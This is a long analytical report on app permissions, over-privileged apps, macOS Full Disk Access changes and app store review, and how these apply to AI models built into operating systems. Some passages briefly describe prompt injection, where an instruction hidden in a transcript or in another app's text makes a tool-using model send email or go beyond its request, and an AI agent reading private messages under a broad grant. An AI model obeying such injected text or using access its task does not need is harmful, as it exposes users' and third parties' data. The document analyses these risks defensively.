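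Responsibility is also harder to assign when no person made the decision. If a user taps "Allow" and the app misuses the data, the platform can point to the user's consent. If software allowed the access, the user might blame the platform, which might blame a vague privacy statement. It seems fair for the platform to answer for the software's mistakes. The user's consent was often nominal anyway, as the coding experiment suggests. More importantly, the platform sets the threshold for allowing access and can measure the resulting errors, which neither the user nor the developer can do.

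Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes leaves some of that burden with the user. This is reasonable if the user gets a few important questions, but less so if the important ones are mixed in with hundreds of trivial ones.

Users may also never learn that the software made a mistake. If it wrongly refuses access, a feature stops working and the user may think the app is broken. If it wrongly allows access, nothing visible happens. Wijesekera and colleagues consider the second error worse, because a user can grant access later but cannot take back data an app has already received. This supports a higher standard for allowing access than for refusing it, and the highest standard for allowing an app to send information off the device rather than summarise it there.

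A record of automatic decisions would help, but few people would read it, just as few regularly check their permission settings. When the software refuses access, notifying the user at the time works better. The system could show a notice that it had stopped the note-taking app from using last year's calendar, and offer to allow it. There is no equally natural moment to notify the user of access that the software allows, and doing so each time would bring back the interruptions that automation was supposed to remove.

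The platform could instead ask the user about a small random sample of the access it had allowed, much as the 2017 researchers did once a day. The answers would not undo a disclosure, but they would show how often the software made wrong decisions and for which users. Software that is accurate on average can still keep making wrong decisions for the people whose preferences are hardest to predict.

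## Do apps get more access than they need?

A wrong decision about access does less damage if the app has little access to begin with. If the note-taking app can read only this week's calendar entries, neither a careless tap nor a mistaken classifier can expose last year's. Since 2011, researchers have measured whether Android apps have more access than they need, usually by looking for permissions that an app's code never uses. This method misses permissions that the code uses but the app doesn't need.

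### How researchers measure over-privilege

Researchers find unused permissions by working out which permission each operating system function requires, listing the functions an app's code calls, and comparing the permissions those functions require with the ones the app requests. If the note-taking app requests access to contacts but its code never calls a function that reads them, the app is over-privileged.

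Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, had to work out almost from scratch which permissions Android required for each operation. Android 2.2 gave apps 8,648 methods, or named operations they could call, and Google's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 of them. Android had no central list either. Its engineers had put permission checks in many parts of the system's code, and a method was protected only if someone had put a check in the right place.

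The researchers modified Android to record every permission check, then called as many methods as they could to see which checks each one triggered. A tool called Randoop generated the calls, using the output of one method as the input to another. It failed on methods that needed an unusual input or had to follow a particular call, so they wrote a second tool that let a person edit the tests. They then checked the results by hand. The tests covered 85% of the interface and found 1,259 methods that needed a permission, 16 times as many as Google had documented.

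They used this map to build Stowaway, a tool that analyses an app's code, and ran it on 940 Android apps. About a third were over-privileged. More than half of those had only one unnecessary permission, and 6% (about 20 apps) had more than four.

Felt and colleagues attributed unnecessary permissions mainly to developers' confusion. If an app fails with a permission error and the developer can't find the answer in the documentation, they may add permissions until the app works. The researchers concluded that most developers were trying to request only the permissions their apps needed.

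However, Stowaway's method makes that conclusion likely, because it counts a permission as used even when the app uses it dishonestly. A torch app that uploaded the user's contact list would pass the test. Unused permissions are therefore mostly mistakes, but they still matter because an attacker who takes over the app gets them too, and a later version can start using them without asking the user again.

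#### Errors in the map

If a map of the permissions each method needs omits one, an app that calls the method seems to have requested that permission for nothing. *NatiDroid* (2021) tested apps against maps from two tools, ARCADE and Axplorer, which marked more than 95% of the apps as over-privileged. But about 71% of the third-party apps had at least one permission that the maps had wrongly marked as unnecessary.

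Most of these errors involved internet access. Android enforces that permission through Linux, the lower-level system it runs on, instead of through its ordinary permission checks, so a map built from those checks can easily miss it. The true rate is not simply 95% minus 71%, because an app can have both a wrongly marked permission and one that really is unnecessary.

Researchers have also built maps from Android's source code, its documentation and the errors it returns when an app lacks a permission. According to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, Stowaway's approach does not scale to recent versions of Android. Stowaway's estimate of one third is therefore good evidence about apps in 2011 but little evidence of the rate today.

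### Permissions accumulate over time

Wei, Gomez and colleagues, in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions between 2009 and 2012. They found that 44.8% of the apps were over-privileged and that the percentage was increasing. The 44.8% is not directly comparable with Stowaway's figure, because the study included only popular apps that had released new versions every year. The increase is more informative than the percentage itself, because the study followed the same apps throughout.

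Developers added permissions much more often than they removed them. About two thirds of the increases included at least one "dangerous" permission. Changes to Android did not explain the trend. Some apps gained, lost and regained dangerous permissions across versions, which Wei and colleagues took as a sign that developers were unsure which ones their apps needed.

They judged developers more harshly than Felt and colleagues had, attributing over-privilege to carelessness at best and greed or malice at worst. The swings in permissions between versions fit confusion better than greed, since a developer who wanted the data would have little reason to give up access to it.

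Over-privilege was more common among apps that came with the phone, at 66% of 346. These apps can hold powerful permissions that ordinary developers cannot get, they do not need the user's approval, and the user usually cannot remove them. A flaw in one of them affects every phone that ships with it.

### Access through other apps and unprotected copies

An app can also have more access than its list of permissions shows. In a separate 2011 paper, *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt and other colleagues described how an app without a permission can get another app to use that permission for it. The app that holds the permission is then called a confused deputy. The researchers built working attacks on some of the apps that came with Android.

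The note-taking app could create this problem by accident. Suppose its developer lets other apps query it about upcoming meetings, so that a clock app can show the next one. If the note-taking app does not check which app sent a query, a game without calendar access could read the calendar one query at a time, and Stowaway would not flag either app.

A language model makes this mistake more serious. An ordinary app offers other apps a fixed set of functions, which its developer can list. If the note-taking app passes another app's text to a model with tools, the other app may be able to request anything the tools can do.

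Felt and her colleagues proposed that the operating system reduce an app's permissions while it handles a request from a less privileged app. The game's question would then fail because the game does not have permission to read the calendar. The clock app's useful request would also fail, unless it had calendar access itself.

Apps can also find protected data in places the permission does not cover. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) ran Android apps on modified phones and checked their network traffic for data the apps had no permission to read. Some apps had found an unprotected copy, such as the location stored inside a photo. Others cooperated with an app that had permission, which saved the phone's identifying number in shared storage where they could read it.

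This method catches things that Stowaway cannot because it monitors what leaves the phone, not what the code appears to request. But it finds only what an app does during the test. A system model that accepts images could provide another way around a permission. For example, an app with access to photos but not location could find out where they were taken by having the model read the street signs in them.

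### When an app cannot ask for less

Sometimes the developer knows exactly what access the app needs, but the platform has no permission that narrow. An internet radio app may need to contact only one server, but Android's internet permission lets it contact any server. Stowaway would not count this app as over-privileged, because the app's code uses the permission.

Google did little about this in Android's early years. Wei and colleagues counted 103 permissions in 2009 and 165 at the end of 2011, but few of the new ones split an existing permission into narrower ones. Ordinary developers could not use 49 of the net 62 permissions added.

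Better documentation, or a tool that warns about unused permissions, can correct a developer's mistake. Neither helps the radio app, because only the platform can create a narrower permission. Apple recently tried to do this on the Mac, after a dispute about an AI agent.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

In 2018, Apple announced that Mac apps would need the user's consent to read email, messages, Safari data and backups, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018). Backup software and some other apps need access to nearly everything on the disk, so Apple also created Full Disk Access, a single permission that removes all these protections.

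Many apps that don't make backups also use Full Disk Access. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, listed apps with the permission on one laptop. Only a handful made backups. The others included an app launcher, a news reader, an American football game and Apple's own image editor, Pixelmator Pro.

Some developers say they have no alternative to requesting broad access. Mac developer Michael Tsai wrote in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) that all but one of his apps use Full Disk Access, because without it important features would work badly or not at all. His spam filter, SpamSieve, needs to read email but not messages or browsing history, and macOS had no way for it to request access to email alone.

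Programs can also get Full Disk Access from the app that starts them. A command-line tool has no window for requesting permission, so macOS finds the app that launched it and applies that app's permissions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that many people therefore give Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac app for typing commands. A coding agent started from Terminal would presumably get the same access.

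#### The dispute over Meta's Muse

In autumn 2026, Jason Aten, who writes for the business magazine *Inc.*, reported that Meta's AI agent, Muse, had uploaded his Mac's message database. Critics replied that this was possible only if Aten had given Muse Full Disk Access. According to one of them, the developer Jeff Johnson, Aten insisted he had not.

Johnson pointed out that a Mac app cannot give itself Full Disk Access or display a standard prompt asking for it. It can only open the right page of System Settings, where the user has to turn on access. Johnson published a recording of Muse opening that page when it first ran. Johnson argued that if Muse had read the messages without permission, it would have exploited a serious unknown flaw in macOS. Heer (2026) also concluded in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* that Aten must have turned on the permission.

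They are probably right, but their argument is based on how macOS is designed to work, not on a record of what happened on Aten's Mac. Users would struggle to settle such a dispute themselves because, as Tsai notes, macOS does not show them what an app has done with Full Disk Access.

Tsai suspects that Muse asked for the permission and that Aten either forgot granting it or did not understand it. That would be unsurprising, given how poorly people understood phone permissions in the earlier studies. With Full Disk Access, the app also writes the instructions for changing the settings. So many ordinary apps require this permission that a request for it no longer seems suspicious.

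Someone installing an agent like Muse may well want it to search their messages. Under the old design, allowing this also meant giving it access to their email, browsing history and backups. With a clearer warning, they would have known this but still could not have shared only their messages.

#### Apple's announcement

In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It said that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's data without their full understanding, and that the risks would "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable. Apple also raised concerns about the privacy of the people users communicate with, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*. Those people have no say in whether an app can read the messages they appear in.

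Developers worried because Apple gave no date and did not explain how the controls would work. Apple described Full Disk Access as a permission for backup apps, so some feared it would take the permission away from other apps. Others remembered a 2024 version of macOS that made users reconfirm screen-recording permissions weekly and after every restart.

#### The changes in macOS 27.3

Apple introduced the controls on 16 November, in the second beta, or test version, of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which gives the app access to only the protected folders the user selects.

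To grant an app full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" and then a red OK button beside each of three warnings. One warns that the app could browse the web as the user, including on bank and medical sites. The user then has to click another button, enter a password and confirm the change (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). Afterwards, a warning symbol stays beside the app in the settings.

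Apple split a second broad permission. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that a single switch in macOS 27.2 let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. macOS 27.3 replaces that switch with two settings. "Accessibility" is for assistive technology such as screen readers. "System & App Protection Override" is for automation and lets the user choose which apps another app can control, for example Mail but not Messages.

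Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that some testers complained they could not dismiss the indicator. One found it especially annoying for window-management apps, which control other apps all day.

Apple made exceptions for apps that need broad access. Developers of backup apps and assistive technology can apply for entitlements that keep the old procedure for new users, and Apple said known apps would keep that procedure for now even without an entitlement. These exceptions are consistent with least privilege, since a backup app has to copy everything.

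The new rules do not affect permissions that users have already granted. Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September will keep sharing everything with it unless they remember to change the setting. This group includes the users whose choices prompted the new rules, and they may be the least likely to revisit the setting.

#### Developers' complaints

Tsai's main complaint about the second beta was that apps still could not specify which folders they needed or check which ones the user had chosen. SpamSieve's users would have to find the right page of System Settings, add the app and select the mail folder themselves. Apple also removed the shortcut of dragging an app into the list. It advised users to contact the developer if they did not know which folders to choose.

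If a user picks too few folders, the app may fail for no obvious reason, and if they pick too many, it again has more access than it needs. Unlike in the old system, users could grant less access, but they wouldn't know how much less would still let the app work. The developer Kevin Grant objected that apps would have to handle every combination of choices, and wanted apps to propose the combination they needed.

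Tsai also asked for read-only access, so that an app could search a folder but not change or delete anything in it. Other platforms have long made this distinction. Android 2.2, for example, let apps set separate permissions for reading and writing the data they shared with other apps, as Felt and colleagues described. Read-only access would stop an agent from deleting email by mistake, but not from uploading it.

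The warnings may also become less effective. Heer gives the example of Unclack, a small app that mutes the microphone while someone types. It has to monitor the keyboard constantly, and macOS cannot easily distinguish it from a program that steals passwords. If harmless apps trigger the same warnings as dangerous ones, people will learn to click through the warnings, as the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment seem to have done.

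Apple seems to have addressed at least part of Tsai's main complaint in the third beta. It added Private Folders, which lets apps request specific sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private*). With this design, SpamSieve could ask for what it needs, and its users would no longer have to guess.

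#### The case that the changes help users

In *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) describes worrying that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access but coming to prefer the new system. Experienced users can still grant full access with a few more clicks, and everyone else can now limit an agent to certain folders. Viticci thinks this could help companies such as Meta and OpenAI if their apps work properly with partial access, because people who do not fully trust them may try an agent that cannot read everything. John Gruber, another writer on Apple who had been worried in October, also thought the changes gave users more control.

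Making folders the default is probably the most useful change, because it also protects people who barely read the warnings. Showing the number of emails could help too, since "41,000 emails" is easier to picture than "full disk access", though nobody appears to have tested whether the number changes people's decisions. The three red buttons are the least promising part, because a person who wants the app to work can click all three without reading them.

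None of this had reached the general public by 8 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how ordinary users respond to the new choices. By then, Apple had issued a release candidate, the version it expects to release if no serious problem appears, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple seeds iOS 27.3 and macOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026).

### What would count as over-privilege for a system model?

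Stowaway works because a call to read contacts shows what kind of access the app is using, but a call to a general-purpose language model shows only that the app is using a model. The note-taking app would make the same call to summarise one meeting as to search a year of calendar entries for signs of illness. Windows uses a single declaration, so an app that sent the model one harmless prompt would count as fully using its permission.

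The prompt could show more about how an app uses the model, but it may not be in the app's code. Many apps assemble prompts while they run, and a developer can store the instructions on a server and change them at any time. An app could therefore pass an inspection and later use the model for something else without an update.

Under a better definition, an app would have more access than it needs if it could give the model data or tools that the user's current task does not require. The same app could have the right access for one request and too much for the next. The definition would need different tests for access to the model's functions, to data and to tools.

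Unneeded access to AI functions is the easiest kind to test for if the platform separates the functions, as Google does with its summarising API and its general one. If an app had permission for both but its code called only the summarising API, a tool like Stowaway could identify the general permission as unnecessary. It could not do this on a platform where one permission covers every function.

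An evaluator could test whether an app gives a model unnecessary data by repeating a task with less data. Suppose the note-taking app gives the model a year of calendar entries to find a group's next meeting. If the model gives the same answer with only the next month's entries, it did not need the other eleven months. A model's answers can vary, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test several times and use tasks that resemble people's real requests.

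Searches are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance which email contains the answer. An agent looking for a flight booking may need to search all 41,000 emails, but the model does not have to read them all. The app could first run an ordinary search for the airline's name and give the model only the ten emails that match, though the app itself would still have broad access to the mailbox. A folder permission like Apple's controls what the app can read but does not require the app to filter emails before giving them to the model.

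Whether a model has too much access to tools depends on what it could do during a request compared with what the request called for. Summarising a recording does not require sending email. If the note-taking app connects the email tool only after the user asks to share the summary, an instruction hidden in the transcript cannot make the model send email while it is summarising. The instruction could still affect the summary, so the app should show the user the text and the recipients before sending it.

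How often the model uses a tool is a poor guide to whether the app needs it. A tool for deleting recordings may be essential even if someone wants it only once a year. A model may also use a tool often simply because it is available, even if the app doesn't need it.

Open-ended requests give honest developers a reason to connect the model to every data source. When a user asks an app to "prepare me for Thursday", the developer cannot know beforehand which sources the model will need. The developer could start with the calendar and add other sources as the model needs them, but the user or software would have to decide on each addition, which leads to interruptions and errors.

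Outside researchers can examine an app's code, but they usually cannot see what it sends to the model on people's own devices. The platform could measure this more easily, but a count of requests like the one in Windows would not be enough. It could record which protected sources and tools each request used, without keeping the text. These records would not prove that an app needed the data, but they would make it easy to spot a note-taking app that used the whole calendar for every summary.

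## Can app store review catch misuse?

An app store could look for misuse before anyone installs an app. Apple vets developers through the entitlement for its server model, and Microsoft did so through its former unlock codes, but app review also examines the finished app. However, reviewers first see an app before it has any users, so they have to judge from a trial how it will behave on thousands or millions of devices. Websites that use Chrome's model don't go through app review.

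### What reviewers can inspect

Apple and Google describe their app reviews only in outline, perhaps to avoid helping people evade them. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), human reviewers work with machine-learning systems that compare apps for similarity, search for malicious patterns and flag suspicious changes in updates. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play, its Android app store, and keeps checking apps afterwards.

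| What reviewers examine | What they may find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The app's code | Banned functions, malware, copies of other apps | Anything that runs on the developer's server |
| The developer's declarations | A missing privacy policy, or statements that conflict | False statements that agree with one another |
| The app's behaviour in a test | Forbidden content, requests for data the app doesn't need | Behaviour that starts later, or that nobody tries to trigger |
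| The developer's identity | Someone the store has already banned | A new developer's intentions |

### Rule-breaking apps submitted by researchers

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Jekyll on iOS*, tested Apple's app review by submitting an app it should have rejected. They hid harmful functions in an open-source news reader and kept them inactive until a server they controlled triggered them. Apple approved the app after seven days. The researchers installed it on their own devices and immediately withdrew it from the store. According to Apple's figures, nobody else had downloaded it. On the test devices, the app could secretly record video, post tweets and dial phone numbers.

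The reasoning behind the test is still relevant, although a single submission cannot show how often review fails and iPhones have changed a great deal since 2013. The researchers imagined a greeting-card app that needs the user's contacts and an internet connection to send cards. A reviewer would have no reason to refuse either permission, and would find nothing in the app's normal operation that uploads the whole address book. The upload becomes possible only when the developer triggers it later.

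Wang and colleagues concluded that Apple should also monitor apps while they run, but did not expect this to solve the problem completely. Once a user has let a greeting-card app read the address book, it is very hard to stop the app from leaking the contacts.

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, ran a much larger test on the add-ons that other companies can write for voice assistants. Amazon calls these add-ons skills, and Google calls them actions. Between April 2019 and July 2020, the researchers submitted 615 add-ons that deliberately broke the stores' rules, for example by asking children for their full names. After each approval, they removed the offending content and deleted any data they had collected.

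| Store and audience | Submitted | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Amazon, children | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
| Google, children | 180 | 44 | 24% |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 skills, or 82%, on the first attempt. It approved the other 41 after the researchers made the forbidden content less likely to appear in a short test. Google's reviewers still rejected the remaining 233 actions when the researchers tried the same method.

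The testers usually tried fewer than three spoken responses from each add-on. Amazon also seemed to trust what developers wrote on a form about their add-ons. One developer stated on the form that a children's add-on collected no personal information. The add-on asked for full names, Amazon's testers or testing software provided them, and Amazon still approved it.

Amazon's review decisions were also inconsistent. Amazon twice rejected a skill containing hate speech, for different reasons, and then approved it with the same content. In another test, the researchers submitted 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, from one account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved them all that day.

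Amazon told the researchers that it had added more checks, so these approval rates may not hold today. But some of the difficulty came from the design of the two systems. An add-on's code ran on the developer's server, where reviewers could not see it, and the developer could change it after approval without another review. *Hey Alexa, Is This Skill Safe*, a study of 90,194 Alexa skills by Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, found the same weakness, according to The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021). It also found that a developer could publish a skill under any name, presumably including a trusted company's.

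Marketplaces that offer skills for AI agents would be just as hard to review if those skills can fetch new instructions from a server.

Cheng and colleagues also tested add-ons from other developers. They found that 31 of the 755 Amazon children's skills they tested broke the rules, compared with one of Google's 114 children's actions. The comparison is rough because they chose Amazon skills that had a privacy policy or poor ratings, which they thought were more likely to have problems.

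### Accuracy of privacy labels

Apple and Google require developers to summarise an app's use of data on its store page. Apple calls this summary a privacy label, and Google calls it the Data safety section. Developers fill in both themselves.

Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. They built equipment to operate the headset automatically, ran each app for 20 minutes and compared the data it sent with what its developer had disclosed in the privacy label, privacy policy and privacy manifest. At least one of these was wrong or incomplete for 188 apps, which is 58% of all the apps and 76% of the 247 that sent any data during the test.

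The labels alone had 1,785 errors. In 1,127 cases, the label omitted a type of data that the app sent, and in the other 658, it listed that data as not collected. Most of the undisclosed data came from components made by other companies, such as analytics and advertising services. Some developers told the researchers they had relied on these companies' descriptions of what the components did. So the developer of the note-taking app could fill in the label honestly and still get it wrong.

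The privacy manifest, which Apple introduced in 2024, is a file inside the app that software can read during review. Only 84 of the apps had one, and 41 of those manifests were inaccurate. In 23 manifests, the developer declared that the app did not track users, although the app sent data to known tracking services. An inaccurate manifest can mislead the store's reviewers as well as users.

Apple reproduced the findings. Ten developers replied to the researchers, and four disputed how the researchers had classified the data or whether the app had sent it. One argued that a code for measuring the success of an advertisement was not a permanent device identifier. Some of the errors are therefore debatable, but a 20-minute test probably missed others.

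Labels for phone apps have similar problems to those for Vision Pro apps. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, which found that the two versions' labels disagreed for 60% of the apps. Unless the two versions of an app handle data differently, at least one of the labels must be wrong. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reviews earlier research that found developers both under-reporting and over-reporting what their apps collect. In one of those studies, researchers watched developers fill in Apple's labels and found that the developers often misunderstood the terms.

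Technical limits seemed to work much better than developers' declarations. Xiong and colleagues never saw an app send raw data from the headset's sensors, although some of the apps could use those sensors. Apple's system processes eye and hand movements itself and does not pass the raw data to ordinary apps, so they cannot leak it even if their developers fill in the label carelessly.

Even an accurate label would include little information about how an app uses the system model. It might show that the note-taking app collects calendar data, but not whether the app gives the model one meeting or a year of entries.

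### Apps that make sexual images of real people

Google bans apps that claim to undress people, and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". In January 2026, *Broken Promises*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could turn a photo of a clothed woman into an image of her naked or in very little clothing. The group used only AI-generated photos of fictional women. Because 38 of the apps were in both stores, there were 64 different apps, with a total of 705 million downloads.

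Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. Three months later, the same group searched both stores for seven terms related to such images and tested the top ten results for each. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could undress women in photos. The group found 31 such apps with age ratings that allowed minors to use them.

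These figures do not show how common such apps are among all photo apps, because the investigators were looking for them. The investigators also counted images of women in bikinis, which some developers say the stores allow. A lawyer for one app said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it followed all the rules.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, used a narrower test, counting only apps that would produce a nude image when putting one person's face on another person's body. They found 420 apps by searching both stores for "face swap". Of these, 155 worked and let the user supply both pictures. They tested each of the 155 by hand with four pairs of artificial images, and 109 (70%) produced nude images without restriction. The share was 80% in Apple's store and 59% on Google Play.

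The apps advertised harmless uses, such as making funny pictures of friends, and many people probably use them for nothing else. None described itself as a tool for making sexual images. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* reports that some face-swapping apps look harmless in Apple's store but advertise sexual images on other sites. A reviewer who read only the store page would not see those advertisements.

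But reviewers could have found the problem by testing the apps, as the researchers did. Unlike the app that Wang and colleagues submitted, which hid its harmful functions until after approval, most of these face-swapping apps hid nothing. A few minutes of testing with four pairs of pictures was enough to show what they would do. Apple and Google could have caught many of them without new technology by testing every app of this kind for its most obvious misuse.

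At least one app in the April investigation used Grok, a model from the AI company xAI, rather than a model built into the phone. These audits are evidence about how well stores review AI features, but they do not show that Apple's or Google's built-in models produce such images.

### Rejection figures and the miss rate

In 2025, Apple rejected over 2 million of the 9.1 million apps and updates that developers submitted, or about 22%. The rejections included 443,000 for privacy violations and 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns.

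In the same year, Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps from Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It also prevented 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data, which suggests that over-privileged apps are still common.

These figures count the bad apps that the stores caught. A store can't calculate its miss rate, the share of all bad apps that got through, without also knowing how many it failed to notice.

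#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a store receives 500,000 submissions, and 5,000 of them (1%) are bad. Its reviewers catch 98% of the bad apps, which is better than any result in the tests above. They reject 4,900 and approve the other 100. If each of those gets 10,000 downloads, people will install bad apps a million times.

Now suppose another store receives 9,800 bad apps and catches only half. It also rejects 4,900, but it lists the other 4,900. Both stores could announce the same number of rejections, although the second has listed 49 times as many bad apps.

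The first store could make its review stricter, but it would probably reject more good apps too. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the 495,000 good apps, it would lose 4,950 of them, slightly more than the number of bad apps it caught.

#### Changes from year to year

Google's 2025 figure was about 26% lower than in 2024, when it blocked 2.36 million apps. Google says its protections are discouraging people from submitting harmful apps, which may well be true. But the figure would also fall if reviewers missed more bad apps. Google has also expanded the automatic checks that developers can run before submitting an app. If honest developers now correct their mistakes earlier, Google will block fewer apps even if the number of malicious ones stays the same.

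Apple's figures are also hard to interpret. Apple counts submissions, so an app rejected three times probably counts as three rejections. A more revealing number is the nearly 59,000 apps that Apple removed because their developers had changed them after approval to commit fraud. They had passed review, usually because there was nothing wrong with them yet. The number is a minimum, because it leaves out the apps that Apple has not caught.

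A store could estimate its miss rate by thoroughly testing a random sample of the apps it lists. It could also submit rule-breaking apps to its reviewers, much as Cheng and colleagues did, and count the approvals. Neither company's summary for 2025 includes the results of such a test.

### Why AI features are harder to review

Suppose the note-taking app gets its instructions for the model from the developer's server. During review, the server sends "Summarise this meeting and list the tasks". A month later, it sends an instruction to note anyone who seems ill or unhappy at work. The app's code hasn't changed, so Apple's systems for spotting suspicious changes in updates would have nothing to examine.

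Honest developers have a good reason to keep instructions on a server. If the model starts giving poor summaries, they can correct the wording within minutes instead of waiting for a review. A store could require developers to include all their instructions in the app, but this would slow such corrections. The requirement also wouldn't cover what users type or what the model reads in a document.

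The platform may also change the model, as Apple did in February 2026, and a reviewer's earlier test results could then be out of date.

A model may also behave differently from one test to the next. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, 16 of the 155 face-swapping apps blocked some of the researchers' attempts but not others. A reviewer who tried such an app only once could easily have judged it safe.

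For example, an app that randomly refuses forbidden requests 75% of the time has a 75% chance of passing one test and a 32% chance of passing four in a row. The real apps may have been reacting to differences between the pictures rather than behaving randomly, but either way reviewers need to try several different requests.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know what the model can do. One app in the April investigation sent users' photos to Grok and produced an image of a woman naked from the waist up. Its developer told the investigators that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and then tightened the app's settings. If the developer really didn't know, it could not have used a form to warn Apple's reviewers.

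System models make parts of app review easier. The platform knows which model the app will use and can test it thoroughly once, instead of testing a different model for every app. It can also filter each request while the app is running, as Windows and Android already do, so a new instruction from the developer's server still has to pass the filter. But a filter for violent or sexual content would not block a politely worded request for a list of unhappy employees. A reviewer would probably object to that request but may never see it.

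### What review does achieve

Review gives developers a reason to fix ordinary mistakes, because the store won't list the app until they do. It also makes developers easier to trace. Google requires developers who publish in its store to prove who they are, so that people it has banned cannot easily return under another name. It is extending this requirement to developers who distribute Android apps elsewhere.

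Identity checks are less useful to people outside the store. Xiong and colleagues found developer contact details for only 119 of the 188 apps with inaccurate disclosures. Some of the emails Tech Transparency Project sent to developers bounced. The stores may have better records, but someone who discovers an app has misused their data may have no way to reach the developer directly.

The threat of a ban probably deters developers with something to lose, such as a company that earns a steady income from a popular app. It matters less to someone who can open another account. Many people were still willing to try in 2025, when Apple rejected more than 138,000 fraudulent attempts to register as a developer. The deterrent effect is difficult to measure because nobody can count the people who were too discouraged to apply.

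Stores can also remove an app once they know it is harmful, and the threat of removal can lead developers to improve it. Within days of the January investigation into sexual images, one developer released stronger filters for its Android app. By April, two other apps had stopped producing nude images, although they would still show women in bikinis.

But the stores removed many of these apps only after outsiders had found them, and by then people had downloaded them millions of times. And if the note-taking app has already uploaded its users' transcripts, removing it from the store protects only people who haven't installed it yet.

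Removing apps will probably work less well against the misuse of private data than against sexual images. Someone who discovers a fake nude picture of themselves may report it. But employees see nothing when an app uses the system model to work out which of them are looking for new jobs, so the store may never receive a complaint.

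## What should an AI permission cover?

App review happens before an app has users, so it cannot limit what the app later gives to a model. The operating system can do so because it receives every request to the system model. But it needs a rule to check each request against, and "permission to use AI" could mean several different rules.

### Four designs

The simplest design is one switch for all use of AI. Windows has one such switch for each app that calls its language model, and a broader one for AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent setting is off by default, only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC. A single switch suits people who want no AI at all, but it is less useful to someone who wants meeting summaries without a model reading their calendar.

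A platform could instead use capability-scoped permissions, each covering one named task, such as summarising, translating or describing images. The app would supply the text and the platform would supply the instruction, much as they do with Google's task-specific APIs. This limits what the app can ask the model to do, but not whose text it can use.

A permission could also control which data the model reads and who receives its output. For example, the user might let the model read one meeting recording and let only the people at the meeting receive the summary. Of the four designs, this is the closest to contextual integrity but the hardest to enforce. The operating system would have to restrict the app's network connections or keep the summary away from the app, for example by displaying it in a part of the screen that the app cannot read.

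Finally, a platform could control only actions, such as sending, deleting and buying, and not reading or analysis. People can probably judge "Email this to Ana?" more easily than "Allow access to the language model?". But analysis can be harmful too. If the note-taking app works out which employees are looking for new jobs, the platform won't detect anything until the app sends the result, and then only if the platform counts an upload to the developer's server as an action.

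### A grant with seven fields

Because the four designs restrict different things, a platform can combine them. It could record each grant as a list of seven fields:

(app, function, sources, recipients, trigger, duration, place of processing)

The trigger is the event that starts the request, such as a button press. The operating system would allow a request only if every field fell within the grant. The table shows a grant for the note-taking app and, for each field, a change that would by itself make the system refuse a request.

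| Field | What the grant allows | A change that would lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| App | The note-taking app | A game asks through the note-taking app |
| Function | Summarising | Answering open-ended questions |
| Sources | The recording the user chose | Last year's calendar entries |
| Recipients | The user and the three others at the meeting | The developer's server |
| Trigger | The user presses "Summarise" | The phone starts charging overnight |
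| Duration | Until the user closes the summary | The following week |
| Place of processing | On the device | The platform's server model |

The function field makes this a capability-scoped permission. The trigger and sources also make it context-scoped, meaning that whether a request is allowed depends on its circumstances. The last field would require the user's agreement if a developer moved a feature from the device to Apple's servers, a change that current permissions do not cover.

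A request must fit entirely within one grant. Suppose the user lets an app summarise recordings for colleagues, and separately lets it search the calendar for the user alone. If the operating system pooled the two grants, the app could search the calendar and send the results to colleagues, which the user never allowed. Checking each request against one grant at a time prevents this, but only if the app cannot save the calendar results and use them in a later request.

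### Limits that pass from inputs to outputs

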